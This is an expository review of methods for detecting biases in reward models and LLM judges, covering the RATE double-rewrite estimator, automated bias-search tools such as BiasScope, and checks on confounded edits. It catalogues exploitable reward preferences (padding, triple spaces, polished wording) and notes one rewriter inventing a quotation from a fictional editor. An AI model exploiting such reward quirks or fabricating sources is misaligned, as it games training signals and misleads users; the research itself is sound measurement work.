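Fein and colleagues present biases related to answer order and model style as new findings for reward models. In one version of the order test, the question listed the options in a sentence and the response was just the correct option. Because rewards are not comparable across prompts, the researchers compared accuracy, meaning how often each model ranked the correct answer highest. Accuracy differed by up to 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last in the question. The DeBERTa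 model did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first.

The model-style result is a correlation. The researchers took 4,800 responses from 24 language models, calculated how predictable each response was to one language model compared with a group of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, although some were between 0.2 and 0.4. If one language model writes better answers, responses in its style will earn higher rewards even from an unbiased reward model. Confirming a model-style bias would therefore require rewriting the same answer in different models' styles.

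### What a short list can and cannot settle

Testing few candidates keeps the number of false findings low. At the usual 0.05 threshold, five harmless candidates produce 0.25 false findings on average, while 300 produce 15. But the number of tests also depends on the number of models. Zhang and colleagues made 42 comparisons by testing six formats on seven models. About two would look significant by chance even if no model had any preference. Preferences as strong as 98% are far beyond what chance would produce.

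With a short list, researchers also have time to examine each candidate properly. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 human judgements per feature, so doing the same for 300 candidates would take 90,000 judgements.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed list of 12 biases on seven reward models and 11 language models that act as judges, starting with 500 sampled pairs per bias. A separate model filtered out edits that had changed which response was better. The researchers measured bias only on pairs that a model had judged correctly before the edit. This matters because an error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, need not come from a preference for an irrelevant feature. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier lists for labelling such errors as biases.

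Testing a fixed list of biases cannot show that a reward model has no others. The lists of Zhang, Jiang, Bharadwaj, Fein and Zhou all include length or verbosity, but none includes the triple spaces between words that Wang and colleagues later found. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues added spaces around punctuation, but they did so in both responses, so a general preference for extra spaces would largely have cancelled out.

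The unlisted biases also matter when developers correct a listed one. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a penalty for length while training a language model. The model's answers became shorter as intended, but they also became overconfident and, on open-ended questions, less accurate. A developer who tested only length would have judged the correction a success.

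## Rewriting a response twice to cancel unwanted changes, 2024 to 2025

When GPT-4o makes a film review more positive, it usually corrects the spelling too, so a reward model's score may then reflect the spelling as well as the praise. Instructions to "change nothing else" do not reliably prevent this. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) allows these off-target changes but compares two texts that should both contain them. Reber and colleagues presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

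Reber and colleagues first used double rewriting to check the rewriter, an idea they credit to Nikolaos Ignatiadis. The rewriter changes an attribute and then changes it back. If it altered nothing else, the rewards after both rewrites should have the same distribution as the rewards of the original responses. When the researchers tested this on the sentiment of chatbot responses, scored with the reward model ArmoRM, the distribution shifted. They then turned the check into an estimator by comparing the two rewrites with each other and leaving out the original response.

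### Comparing one edited text with another

Let $y$ be an original response, $R(y)$ its reward, and $\text{Re}(y,a)$ the rewriter's version of $y$ with the attribute set to $a$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out. With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of the attribute on one response is

$$\delta_{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } A=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } A=0 \end{cases}$$

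RATE replaces the original response with a rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta_{\text{double}} = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } A=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } A=0 \end{cases}$$

Each line subtracts the reward without the attribute from the reward with it. The average over responses that originally had the attribute estimates the ATT, and the average over the others estimates the ATU. Weighting the two averages by group size gives the ATE.

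One of the film reviews with scrambled spelling opened with "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The attribute under test was whether a review starts with a vowel, so GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some", but it also corrected the typos. The second rewrite restored "It was great" but kept the corrected spelling.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
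| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

A single rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. Rewriting twice gives an effect of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Another review in the same test had no typos and began with a consonant, in "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". GPT-4o changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend" to start it with a vowel, and the second rewrite changed this to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites say "ex-girlfriend", so that change could not affect the comparison between them. The rewards for the original and the two rewrites were −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, which gives an effect of 0 with one rewrite and −0.1 with two.

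The second rewrite therefore adds a little noise. If these two reviews were the whole sample, the estimated ATE would be −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two. This noise averages out over many reviews, but the error from the typos would remain however many reviews the researchers collected.

### Why the changes cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the features of a response into three groups. $A$ is the attribute under test. $Z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language. $\xi$ is everything else the rewriter might change, such as spelling and formatting.

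The first assumption is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the edit, so the features in $\xi$ follow the same probability distribution after any rewrite, whether the rewriter added the attribute or removed it. The changes can still vary between rewrites. For example, the rewriter could leave a typo in one text in ten, as long as it did so equally often in both directions. The proof also treats each rewrite as a fresh draw from this distribution, so the number of typos left in a text cannot depend on how many there were before the rewrite.

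The second assumption is that the effects add up without interacting:

$$R = f(A,Z) + g(\xi)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the reward that comes from the attribute and the unchanged features, and $g$ is the part from the features in $\xi$. A typo, for example, must lower the reward by the same amount for positive and negative reviews.

Take a response that has the attribute. Let $\xi_0$ be its original off-target features, $\xi_1$ those after the first rewrite, and $\xi_2$ those after the second. The three rewards are

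$$\begin{aligned} R(y) &= f(1,Z) + g(\xi_0) \\ R(\text{Re}(y,0)) &= f(0,Z) + g(\xi_1) \\ R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) &= f(1,Z) + g(\xi_2) \end{aligned}$$

A perfect edit would change $A$ and keep $\xi_0$, so the true effect is $f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)$. Subtracting the second line from the first and from the third gives

$$\begin{aligned} \delta_{\text{single}} &= \text{true effect} + g(\xi_0) - g(\xi_1) \\ \delta_{\text{double}} &= \text{true effect} + g(\xi_2) - g(\xi_1) \end{aligned}$$

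With one rewrite, the error is the difference between the original text and the tidied one, such as the 2.0 points lost to typos. With two rewrites, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, so $g(\xi_1)$ and $g(\xi_2)$ have the same mean and the error averages to zero. The same steps work for a response without the attribute.

The paper's theorem states this result for whole samples. It also assumes that rewards have upper and lower limits, the responses are independent draws from one population, and that population contains responses both with and without the attribute. RATE's estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are then unbiased, meaning that they would be right on average over many samples. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the sample size roughly halves it.

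The same algebra shows why one rewrite is sometimes enough to estimate the ATE. For a response without the attribute, the single-rewrite error has the opposite sign, $g(\xi_1) - g(\xi_0)$. If half the responses have the attribute and tidying helps both halves equally, the two errors cancel in the ATE, although the ATT and ATU are both still wrong. The errors did not cancel in the vowel example because only the reviews that started with a vowel had typos.

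### Edits that are not mirror images

The first assumption fails when adding an attribute has side effects that removing it does not. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and ignores tone, so the true effect of a formal tone is zero. Suppose also that the rewriter adds 40 words whenever it makes a response formal, but keeps the length the same when it makes one informal. The results for original responses of 200 words are as follows.

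| Original response | Words in original, first rewrite, second rewrite | Effect with one rewrite | Effect with two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 200, 240, 240 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Formal | 200, 200, 240 | 0 | +0.4 |

The second rewrite corrects the error for informal responses but creates one for formal responses. If 30% of the responses are formal, the estimated ATE is 0.7 × 0.4 = +0.28 with one rewrite and 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12 with two. If 70% are formal, the two estimates swap, and the second rewrite makes the estimate worse. Many suspected biases concern attributes that are rare in ordinary responses, so a second rewrite would mostly remove this particular error when testing them.

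A rewriter that corrects only some of the typos breaks the first assumption in another way, because the number of typos left after a rewrite depends on how many there were before. Suppose the typos in a review lower its score by 2.0 points and each rewrite removes 80% of the remaining penalty. The penalty is then 0.4 points after the first rewrite and 0.08 after the second. For a review that starts with a vowel, one rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 + 0.4 = −1.6, and two give −0.08 + 0.4 = +0.32. The second estimate is much closer to the true value of zero, but its error has the opposite sign.

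Sometimes the first rewrite destroys information that the second cannot recover. Reber and colleagues print excerpts from randomly sampled rewrites with their ArmoRM scores, which are on that model's own scale. One original response, which counted as helpful, described a conversation about treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164. The unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking," scored 0.047. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to be helpful again, the result asked the user for more details and scored 0.040. Helpfulness therefore appears to raise the reward by 0.117 with one rewrite and to lower it by 0.007 with two. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here, because the two-rewrite estimate compares two unhelpful texts.

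Seven of the eight excerpts for helpfulness began as helpful responses. The average effect for those seven is about +0.038 with one rewrite and almost exactly zero with two. Seven texts are far too few to estimate an effect, but they show that a second rewrite can hide a real preference as well as remove a false one.

### Effects that do not add up

The second assumption fails if a reward model reacts to an attribute only in certain kinds of text. Suppose it gives these scores to film reviews.

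| | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 3 | 1 |
| Negative review | 2 | 1 |

Positive sentiment adds one point to a clean review and nothing to a review with typos. If half the reviews of each sentiment have typos, the true ATE is 0.5. If the rewriter corrects every typo in both directions, so that the first assumption holds, RATE compares only clean texts and gives an effect of 1.0, twice the true value. A single rewrite gives 0 for the positive reviews and 1.5 for the negative ones. The average, 0.75, is also wrong but happens to be closer.

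RATE measured the effect of sentiment in clean text. Language models mostly write clean text, so this effect may be a better guide to what a model would learn in training than the effect in badly spelled reviews. But the result applies to text in the rewriter's style, and a different rewriter could produce a different number even if neither made a mistake.

The rewriter also determines how strongly a response expresses an attribute. One response in a dataset of chatbot conversations called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but was labeled as negative. GPT-4o rewrote it to call the soup "wonderful", then rewrote that version to call it "disappointing". The original scored 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051, so the estimated effect of positive sentiment is +0.002 with one rewrite and +0.052 with two. Using two rewrites compares praise with criticism instead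 of comparing two kinds of praise. This is closer to what most people would mean by sentiment, but it reveals little about the original response.

Reber and colleagues noticed a related problem with neutral texts. After two rewrites, a question about whether folded clothes should be "perfectly square" became one about whether they should be "frustratingly square". The researchers recommend checking for such cases by eye and say they used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

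### Tests with a known answer

To test whether the errors cancel in practice, the researchers needed attributes whose true effects they could predict. In the vowel test, which used the reward model FsfairX, the single-rewrite estimate and the naive comparison of averages both became more negative as the researchers scrambled more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence that a second rewrite can remove a large error, but the test suits the method unusually well. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever way it has to change the first letter, so the first assumption holds almost exactly.

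For a harder test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Like a reward model, the classifier gives a text a score, but the score should depend on whether a review is positive, not on its length. The researchers made 11 samples of film reviews. Length and sentiment were unrelated in the first sample and more strongly linked in each later one, until every positive review in the last sample was long and every negative review was short. The paper gives a sample size of 9,374, but the counts in its appendix add up to 9,148.

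The naive estimate of the effect of length changed sharply as the two features became more closely related, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards but also stayed fairly close to zero, so the second rewrite made only a modest difference. Some of the single-rewrite errors may have cancelled out between long and short reviews, because half the reviews in every sample were long.

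A third test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for qualities such as helpfulness and complexity. The researchers made helpfulness and complexity increasingly correlated and estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. They did not know the true effect but expected it to be positive and constant. The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate somewhat steadier. This result is weaker evidence than the vowel test because a constant estimate can still be wrong.

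Reber and colleagues suggest that other researchers use tests of this kind to check whether errors cancel with their own rewriter and attribute. They would select samples in which an off-target feature correlates with the attribute to different degrees, and see whether the estimate changes. This check can detect errors that depend on the original texts, but it can miss an asymmetry that the rewriter introduces every time. The rewriter that adds 40 words to every formal version would pass, because with half the responses formal, the double-rewrite estimate would be +0.2 in every sample, however strongly length and formality were correlated, even though the true effect is zero.

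### Length and complexity in real reward models

The researchers then applied RATE to FsfairX, ArmoRM and the OffsetBias model, a retrained version of FsfairX, and expressed the effects as Cohen's d. RATE's estimates were smaller than the naive ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, but larger for sentiment. Correlations in the data can thus make an effect look smaller or larger than it is.

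The printed excerpts suggest how a second rewrite could shrink the measured preference for length. In ELI5, a collection of answers to questions from the public, one short answer began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", without a capital letter. GPT-4o's task was only to make the answer longer, but it also turned the opening into a polished sentence about how control schemes had evolved. The second rewrite shortened the answer and kept the polish. The original scored 0.117, the first rewrite 0.155 and the second 0.147. Making the answer longer therefore appears to add 0.038 when the first rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.007 when it is compared with the second rewrite.

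The other excerpts show a similar pattern. Of the eight ELI5 answers, four began in the long group and four in the short group. With one rewrite, the longer version scored higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With two rewrites, it scored higher in five and lower in three, and the average difference was 0.002. In these few answers, therefore, much of the apparent reward for length seems to be a reward for tidier writing.

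The OffsetBias model is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, including a preference for long answers. RATE's estimates suggest that the retraining reduced the length bias by less than the naive figures imply, and that it may also have made the model penalise complexity.

Nobody knows the true effects in these models, so a gap between RATE and another method cannot by itself show which one is right. The two edits may also not mirror each other for length. GPT-4o has to drop some facts when it shortens a detailed answer, and it may replace them with padding when it lengthens the answer again. RATE would then compare a short answer with a padded one, and could underestimate how much the reward model raises its score for long answers that are full of facts. This is a reason to doubt that length bias is mostly an artefact, even if the naive estimates are far too high.

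### Cost and limits

Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. At the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers, editing each review once would have cost $16,250. Double rewriting still needs twice as many edits as single rewriting, and Wang and colleagues later used single rewrites with other safeguards when they tested large numbers of candidate biases.

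Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs with RATE, but used only the half of the method that estimates the ATU, because they always strengthened the feature first. Their instructions also show how hard it is to make the two edits symmetrical. They told GPT-4o to make an answer vague by briefly covering a wider range of topics, then to undo this by choosing the most relevant topic, explaining it in more depth, and keeping the answer about as long as the vague version. The length instruction removes one obvious difference between the two texts, but the second edit still adds new material, which could be more or less accurate than what it replaces.

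Reber and colleagues needed several attempts to write the instructions for GPT-4o. When a response was itself a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they had to forbid this explicitly. They advise researchers to read samples of the output and revise the instructions until the target attribute changes as intended. Reading samples is less useful for finding off-target changes, which can be small and varied.

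Reber and colleagues acknowledge that RATE works only for attributes that a rewriter can change while keeping the rest of the response roughly intact. There is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so people have to judge whether an edit is good enough. In a summary for general readers, the researchers say only that rewriting twice "helps reduce" measurement errors, which is more cautious than the theorem but fits the excerpts better. RATE also measures only the reward model, and they leave open how strongly a measured effect would change the behaviour of a language model trained on its scores.

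## Search tools that propose and accept biases on their own, from early 2026

With RATE, a person still had to decide which attribute to test. In February 2026, two teams published tools that leave this choice to a language model. Earlier teams had tested between 5 and 28 features each. Wang and colleagues tested about 320 candidate biases for each of 20 topics, or roughly 6,400 in total. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for biases in language models that act as judges and reported up to 48 for a single judge. Nobody can closely examine so many candidates, so the results depend heavily on each tool's rule for accepting a candidate, and the two teams chose very different rules.

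### From scored answers to 320 candidates

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as medical advice, workplace emails and opinions on political events, and generated user prompts for each one. Six language models of different sizes answered the prompts, and the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed features that might explain the order. The researchers reversed the scores beforehand, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared to have the lowest. This encouraged the language model to look for faults in the answers the reward model favoured. After merging similar proposals, the researchers had 64 starting candidates per topic.

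The search then runs in rounds. A rewriter adds each candidate attribute to a sample of responses, and the tool calculates the bias strength. A first filter removes up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest bias strengths, but keeps any with a bias strength above zero. The judge then compares the remaining pairs. A second filter removes up to 30% of the candidates, starting with the highest judge win rates, but keeps any with a win rate below one half. Filtering on reward first reduces the number of judge calls, which were the main cost.

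The tool gives priority to remaining candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures, where a higher bias strength (reward difference) and a lower judge win rate are better. A candidate with a bias strength of 1.5 and a win rate of 40% can survive alongside one with 0.5 and 5%. A third with 0.4 and 45% ranks lower because the first beats it on both measures. A language model then uses each survivor's earlier results to write four variations of it, and these "mutations" enter the next round. The table shows the numbers for one topic before the tool merges duplicates.

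| Step | New candidates | Carried over | Prompts per candidate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 64 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Round 2 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Round 3 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Round 4 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Round 5 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 10 |
| Validation | 0 | 10 | | usually 0 to 5 |

The five rounds involve about 11,000 combinations of a candidate and a prompt for a single topic, far too many to edit by hand.

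High bias strengths in the early rounds are weak evidence, because 16 prompts is a small sample. If none of the 64 starting candidates had any effect, each prompt supplied one pair, and the reward differences had a standard deviation of 1.5, each candidate's mean would have a standard error of 1.5/√16, or 0.375. The highest of the 64 means would then be around 0.9. A search that keeps the highest values will therefore keep some candidates that scored high by chance.

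For this reason, the tool validates the last ten candidates separately. Three different rewriters make the edits, and the tool runs one-sided t-tests on the results to check whether a mean differs from a given value in the suspected direction. To count as a bias, a candidate must meet the conditions on both reward and the judge's preference. The threshold is stricter than usual because the tool tests several candidates.

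Of the 20 topics, 7 produced a total of 17 candidates that reached the final test, which used prompts that the search had not used. Ten of the 17 met both conditions again. The 17 are much more specific than the entries on the earlier lists. One was ending answers about Python with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", another was offering a silent version of each idea in answers about video ideas, and a third was adding a short quotation from a named official without a source. In one pair for the third, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll, and the original answer says that it cannot provide this information. The edited answer adds a quotation from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe, whom the rewriter apparently invented.

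### Recall and search depth

The other 13 topics may contain no biases of this kind, or the search may have missed them. To find out what the first step can detect, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards three attributes: affirmative openings such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used the same reward model to assign rewards and to act as the judge. When a response contained the attribute, they added a fixed amount to its reward and subtracted the same amount from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

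For affirmative openings, the language model could still propose the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. Wang and colleagues infer that the model does not rely strictly on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It may have proposed a bias that was already known, since Zhang and colleagues had described biases toward both affirmative openings and lists in 2024. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool finds biases that nobody has described before.

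The model also found the attribute most often when many of the sampled responses had it and many others did not. Each success rate comes from only 10 trials, so a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%. But the general pattern makes sense, because a model is unlikely to notice a feature that appears in none of the answers it reads. Triple spaces were absent from the ordinary answers to political questions, and the triple-space candidate reached the final test as a descendant of earlier candidates. Mutation can therefore find attributes that a model would probably miss if it only read the scored answers.

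Wang and colleagues compared three ways of searching with the same total of 320 candidates. The main version used five rounds with four variations per survivor, and the second used three rounds with eight. The third tested all 320 candidates in one round, without using any results to write new ones. By the same arithmetic as before, the main version involves about 10% more candidate-prompt pairs than the other two, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

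To score each version, the researchers wanted to reward strong biases without counting near-copies several times. They sorted the accepted attributes $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ from the highest bias strength to the lowest and calculated

$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big)$$

where DABS stands for diversity-adjusted bias strength, $R(A_i)$ is the bias strength, and $e_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the attribute's description. The product $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. The first attribute counts in full. Suppose it is "triple spaces", with a bias strength of 1.2, and the second is "extra spaces between words", with a bias strength of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.9. The second then adds only 0.1, for a total of 1.3.

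The five-round version scored best, followed by the three-round and one-round versions. The order was roughly consistent across topics, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any accepted attributes. On a single topic, three equally good versions would finish in this order by chance one time in six. The researchers say firm conclusions would need more runs.

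The six topics also do not include political opinions, where the main search found the triple spaces, even though one of the three versions used the same settings as the main search. The results therefore seem to vary from run to run, and a developer who finds no biases in one search cannot conclude that the reward model has none. Wang and colleagues, who presented the tool at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested only reward models from the Skywork-V2 family.

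### How BiasScope finds and accepts a bias

Developers use language model judges to compare chatbots and select training data. Unlike most reward models, a judge can generate text explaining its choice, and BiasScope uses that text to look for biases.

The tool starts with a library of seven known biases, including length, position and deference to authority. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, takes pairs of answers from RewardBench and rewrites the worse answer in each to appeal to a randomly chosen bias from the library. The judge then picks an answer and gives its reasons. When it picks the worse one, the tool asks it to explain that choice in more detail. The teacher reads this explanation, decides whether a cognitive bias caused the error, and names and defines the bias if so. The tool then merges similar entries into a list of new candidate biases.

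To test a candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. If $\text{Err}_0$ is the judge's error rate on the original pairs and $\text{Err}_b$ its error rate after edits for candidate $b$, the tool accepts the candidate when

$$\text{Err}_b > \text{Err}_0$$

Accepted candidates join the library, and the process repeats up to four times. Lai and colleagues presented these results on seven judges at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

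| Judge | Validated biases | Original error rate | Average error rate after accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

An advantage of this design is that it needs no second judge to decide whether a preference is harmful, because an edit does harm if it leads a judge to choose a wrong answer over a right one. But the last column averages only over candidates that had already raised the error rate, so an increase there was guaranteed.

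### Why candidates with no effect can pass

Suppose an edit has no systematic effect but changes 100 of the judge's 620 decisions, because many decisions are close and any new wording can flip them. Each change is then equally likely to make a right decision wrong or a wrong one right. The error rate rises if more than 50 of the changes make a right decision wrong. The changes split exactly 50–50 about 8% of the time, and the other 92% is divided equally between a rise and a fall. The rule therefore has a 46% chance of accepting such a candidate.

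In general, if an edit without any effect changes $m$ decisions,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P(\text{exact tie})\big)$$

which approaches one half as $m$ grows. A larger set of test pairs does not solve the problem, because the rule accepts any rise, however small. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would accept at most about 5% of such candidates. With 100 changed decisions, the error rate would have to rise by about 3 percentage points to pass.

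The detailed results for Qwen3-8B show how much the missing test matters. The tool accepted "moral licensing", the idea that good behaviour seems to excuse bad behaviour, when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% across the four rounds. The next weakest candidate, "stereotype bias", raised the error rate by 0.8 points, or about five pairs.

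The other 12 accepted biases raised it by between 3.8 and 10.1 points. Chance could explain some of the smaller increases if the edits changed many decisions, but it cannot plausibly explain the largest ones. Most of the accepted edits therefore probably made the wrong answers more convincing to this judge, but the increases don't show whether the named bias was the reason.

This is hard to tell because the teacher's instructions ask for a revised answer that reflects the bias, but also for "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness". A large language model that rewrites a wrong answer this way may mislead a smaller judge whichever bias it was told to reflect. Lai and colleagues list preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations among the biases of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A judge could favour each in different situations, but general polishing would produce the same result. Testing rewrites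 that follow the same instructions without naming any bias would show how much of the increase comes from polishing.

The number of validated biases is also a poor measure of how biased a judge is. Lai and colleagues observe that larger Qwen2.5 models have fewer biases, with 48, 27 and 19 for the three sizes from smallest to largest. But a weaker judge makes more mistakes, which gives the teacher more explanations to turn into candidates, and nearly half of the candidates with no effect will pass validation. The count depends on the amount of data too. In a single round on a larger dataset, the tool found 12 biases in Mistral-7B with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it. The lists also contain overlapping entries, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias", and the 14 for Qwen3-8B include length bias, which was in the starting library.

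### Checks on changed answers and length

Lai and colleagues tested two other explanations for the higher error rates. One is that the teacher sometimes corrected the wrong answer by accident, despite instructions to keep the final answer word for word, so choosing that answer was no longer a mistake. To check this, they had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the final answers in each pair. The answers matched in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 edited pairs (8.5%).

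Accidental corrections can therefore explain at most about 2 points of an increase. The average increase across the seven judges was 6.9 points, so accidental corrections can't explain the results as a whole, though they could still explain the small effects of individual biases such as moral licensing and stereotype bias. They were also more common among edits that misled a judge. When the team built a harder version of JudgeBench from 1,341 edited pairs that had misled another judge, it removed 163 (12%) because the two answers agreed.

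The other explanation is length. The teacher's instructions were to keep the length about the same unless the bias concerned length, but its edited RewardBench answers were almost a third longer than the originals. Lai and colleagues cut them back to roughly the original length and measured the error rates again. They used RewardBench for this because cutting the JudgeBench answers could have interfered with the judgments.

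| Wrong answers shown to the judge | Llama-3.1-8B error rate | Mistral-7B error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Edited for discovered biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same edits, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Edited only to exploit length bias | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| The same edits, cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

The researchers conclude that length is not the main cause, because the shortened answers still produced more errors than the originals, by 2.2 points on average, whereas edits based on length alone did not. But cutting the answers removed most of the effect, reducing the increase in errors from 21.5 to 3.0 points for Llama and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Mistral. Some of this drop may be due to the missing endings, since an answer that stops in the middle is less convincing. The check therefore supports a small effect beyond length, but doesn't show how much of the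 rest is due to length. Having the teacher write edits of exactly the original length would separate the effect of length from that of the missing endings.

Lai and colleagues also repeated the search with other teachers. They expected a weaker teacher to introduce more false biases, but it found fewer biases. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B found 9 and the larger GPT-OSS-120B found 19. They take this as evidence that the biases belong to the judges. The result fits the other explanation equally well, since a stronger teacher should also be better at making a wrong answer persuasive.

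### A later rule with two conditions

In September 2026, He and colleagues trained a language model to propose explanations that pass their two-way test, which requires the reward to rise after adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and fall after removing it from the higher-scoring one. Training raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48%, depending on the models involved. Explanations drawn from Jiang and colleagues' 15 fixed attributes passed in 19% to 23% of cases.

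This rule is stricter than BiasScope's, but it also lacks a significance test. If a behaviour has no effect and each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the reward, it passes both tests 25% of the time. The pass rate could be higher if the rewriter makes poor responses better and good responses worse, because both changes go in the required direction. A pass rate of 48% is well above the 25% expected under that assumption, but a single pass is weak evidence for any one explanation.

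He and colleagues then applied their trained model to 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They filtered and grouped the proposed explanations into six suspected biases, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's own details. Grouping helps because a behaviour that recurs across many pairs is less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the six biases.

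The researchers also retrained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer showed one of these behaviours. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the six suspected biases can account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

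## Checking that an edit changed only the suspected attribute

An automated search depends on thousands of edits that nobody has read. If a rewriter adds an attribute and also changes something else that affects the reward, the edit is confounded, and the measured bias strength mixes the two effects. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this through their instructions to the rewriters, then ran four checks on the edited responses.

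The rewriter receives the prompt, the original response and a description of the attribute to add. Its instructions are to make "minimal, targeted" changes and not to correct mistakes or remove harmful content unless the attribute requires this. It must also keep all other attributes the same, and the instructions normally list only two of these: approximate length, and style and tone. For tests of formatting, the researchers added factual content and other formatting to the list.

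Some attributes make these instructions impossible to follow. A rewriter can't replace short lines with "long, multi-sentence bullets" and keep the length the same, and it can't add a sentence to a five-word refusal without making it much longer.

### Four checks on the edits

The checks cover the 17 candidates that reached the final test. The rewriters were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, from three companies.

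| Check | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | GPT-5 mini decided whether edited responses had the attribute | 77.3% to 99.9%, and above 91% for 16 of the 17 attributes |
| Agreement | The researchers correlated the reward changes produced by each pair of rewriters | Correlations of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53 |
| Rubric | GPT-5 mini scored from 1 to 10 how well each edit avoided unnecessary changes | 95% to 99% of edits scored 9 or 10, depending on the rewriter |
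| Guessing | One language model guessed the attribute from the two responses, and another rated the guess from 1 to 5 | 93% of guesses scored 4 or 5 |

Fidelity shows only that the intended change took place. A rewriter that replaced the whole answer with a better one could still reach 100%.

The guessing check is more demanding, because a guess will be wrong if another change is more obvious than the intended one. But it can miss a second, less obvious change. In one pair, a user asks for confirmation that aircraft trails are a cover story for "chemtrails", and the original response is "I can't help with that." The edited response adds that a user in distress should consider speaking with a mental health professional. A model would easily guess that attribute, but it probably wouldn't mention that the response had grown from 5 words to 18.

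The rubric mentions length and reserves a score of 10 for edits that change nothing except the attribute. A strict judge could not have given the chemtrails edit a 10, yet between 78% and 86% of each rewriter's edits received one. In five of the 15 randomly chosen pairs the researchers print, a short refusal gains a new sentence. GPT-5 mini may therefore have been lenient about length, especially when the attribute required extra text. It also scored its own edits alongside those of the other two rewriters. A change that looks minor to a judge can still have a large effect on a reward model, as the triple spaces show.

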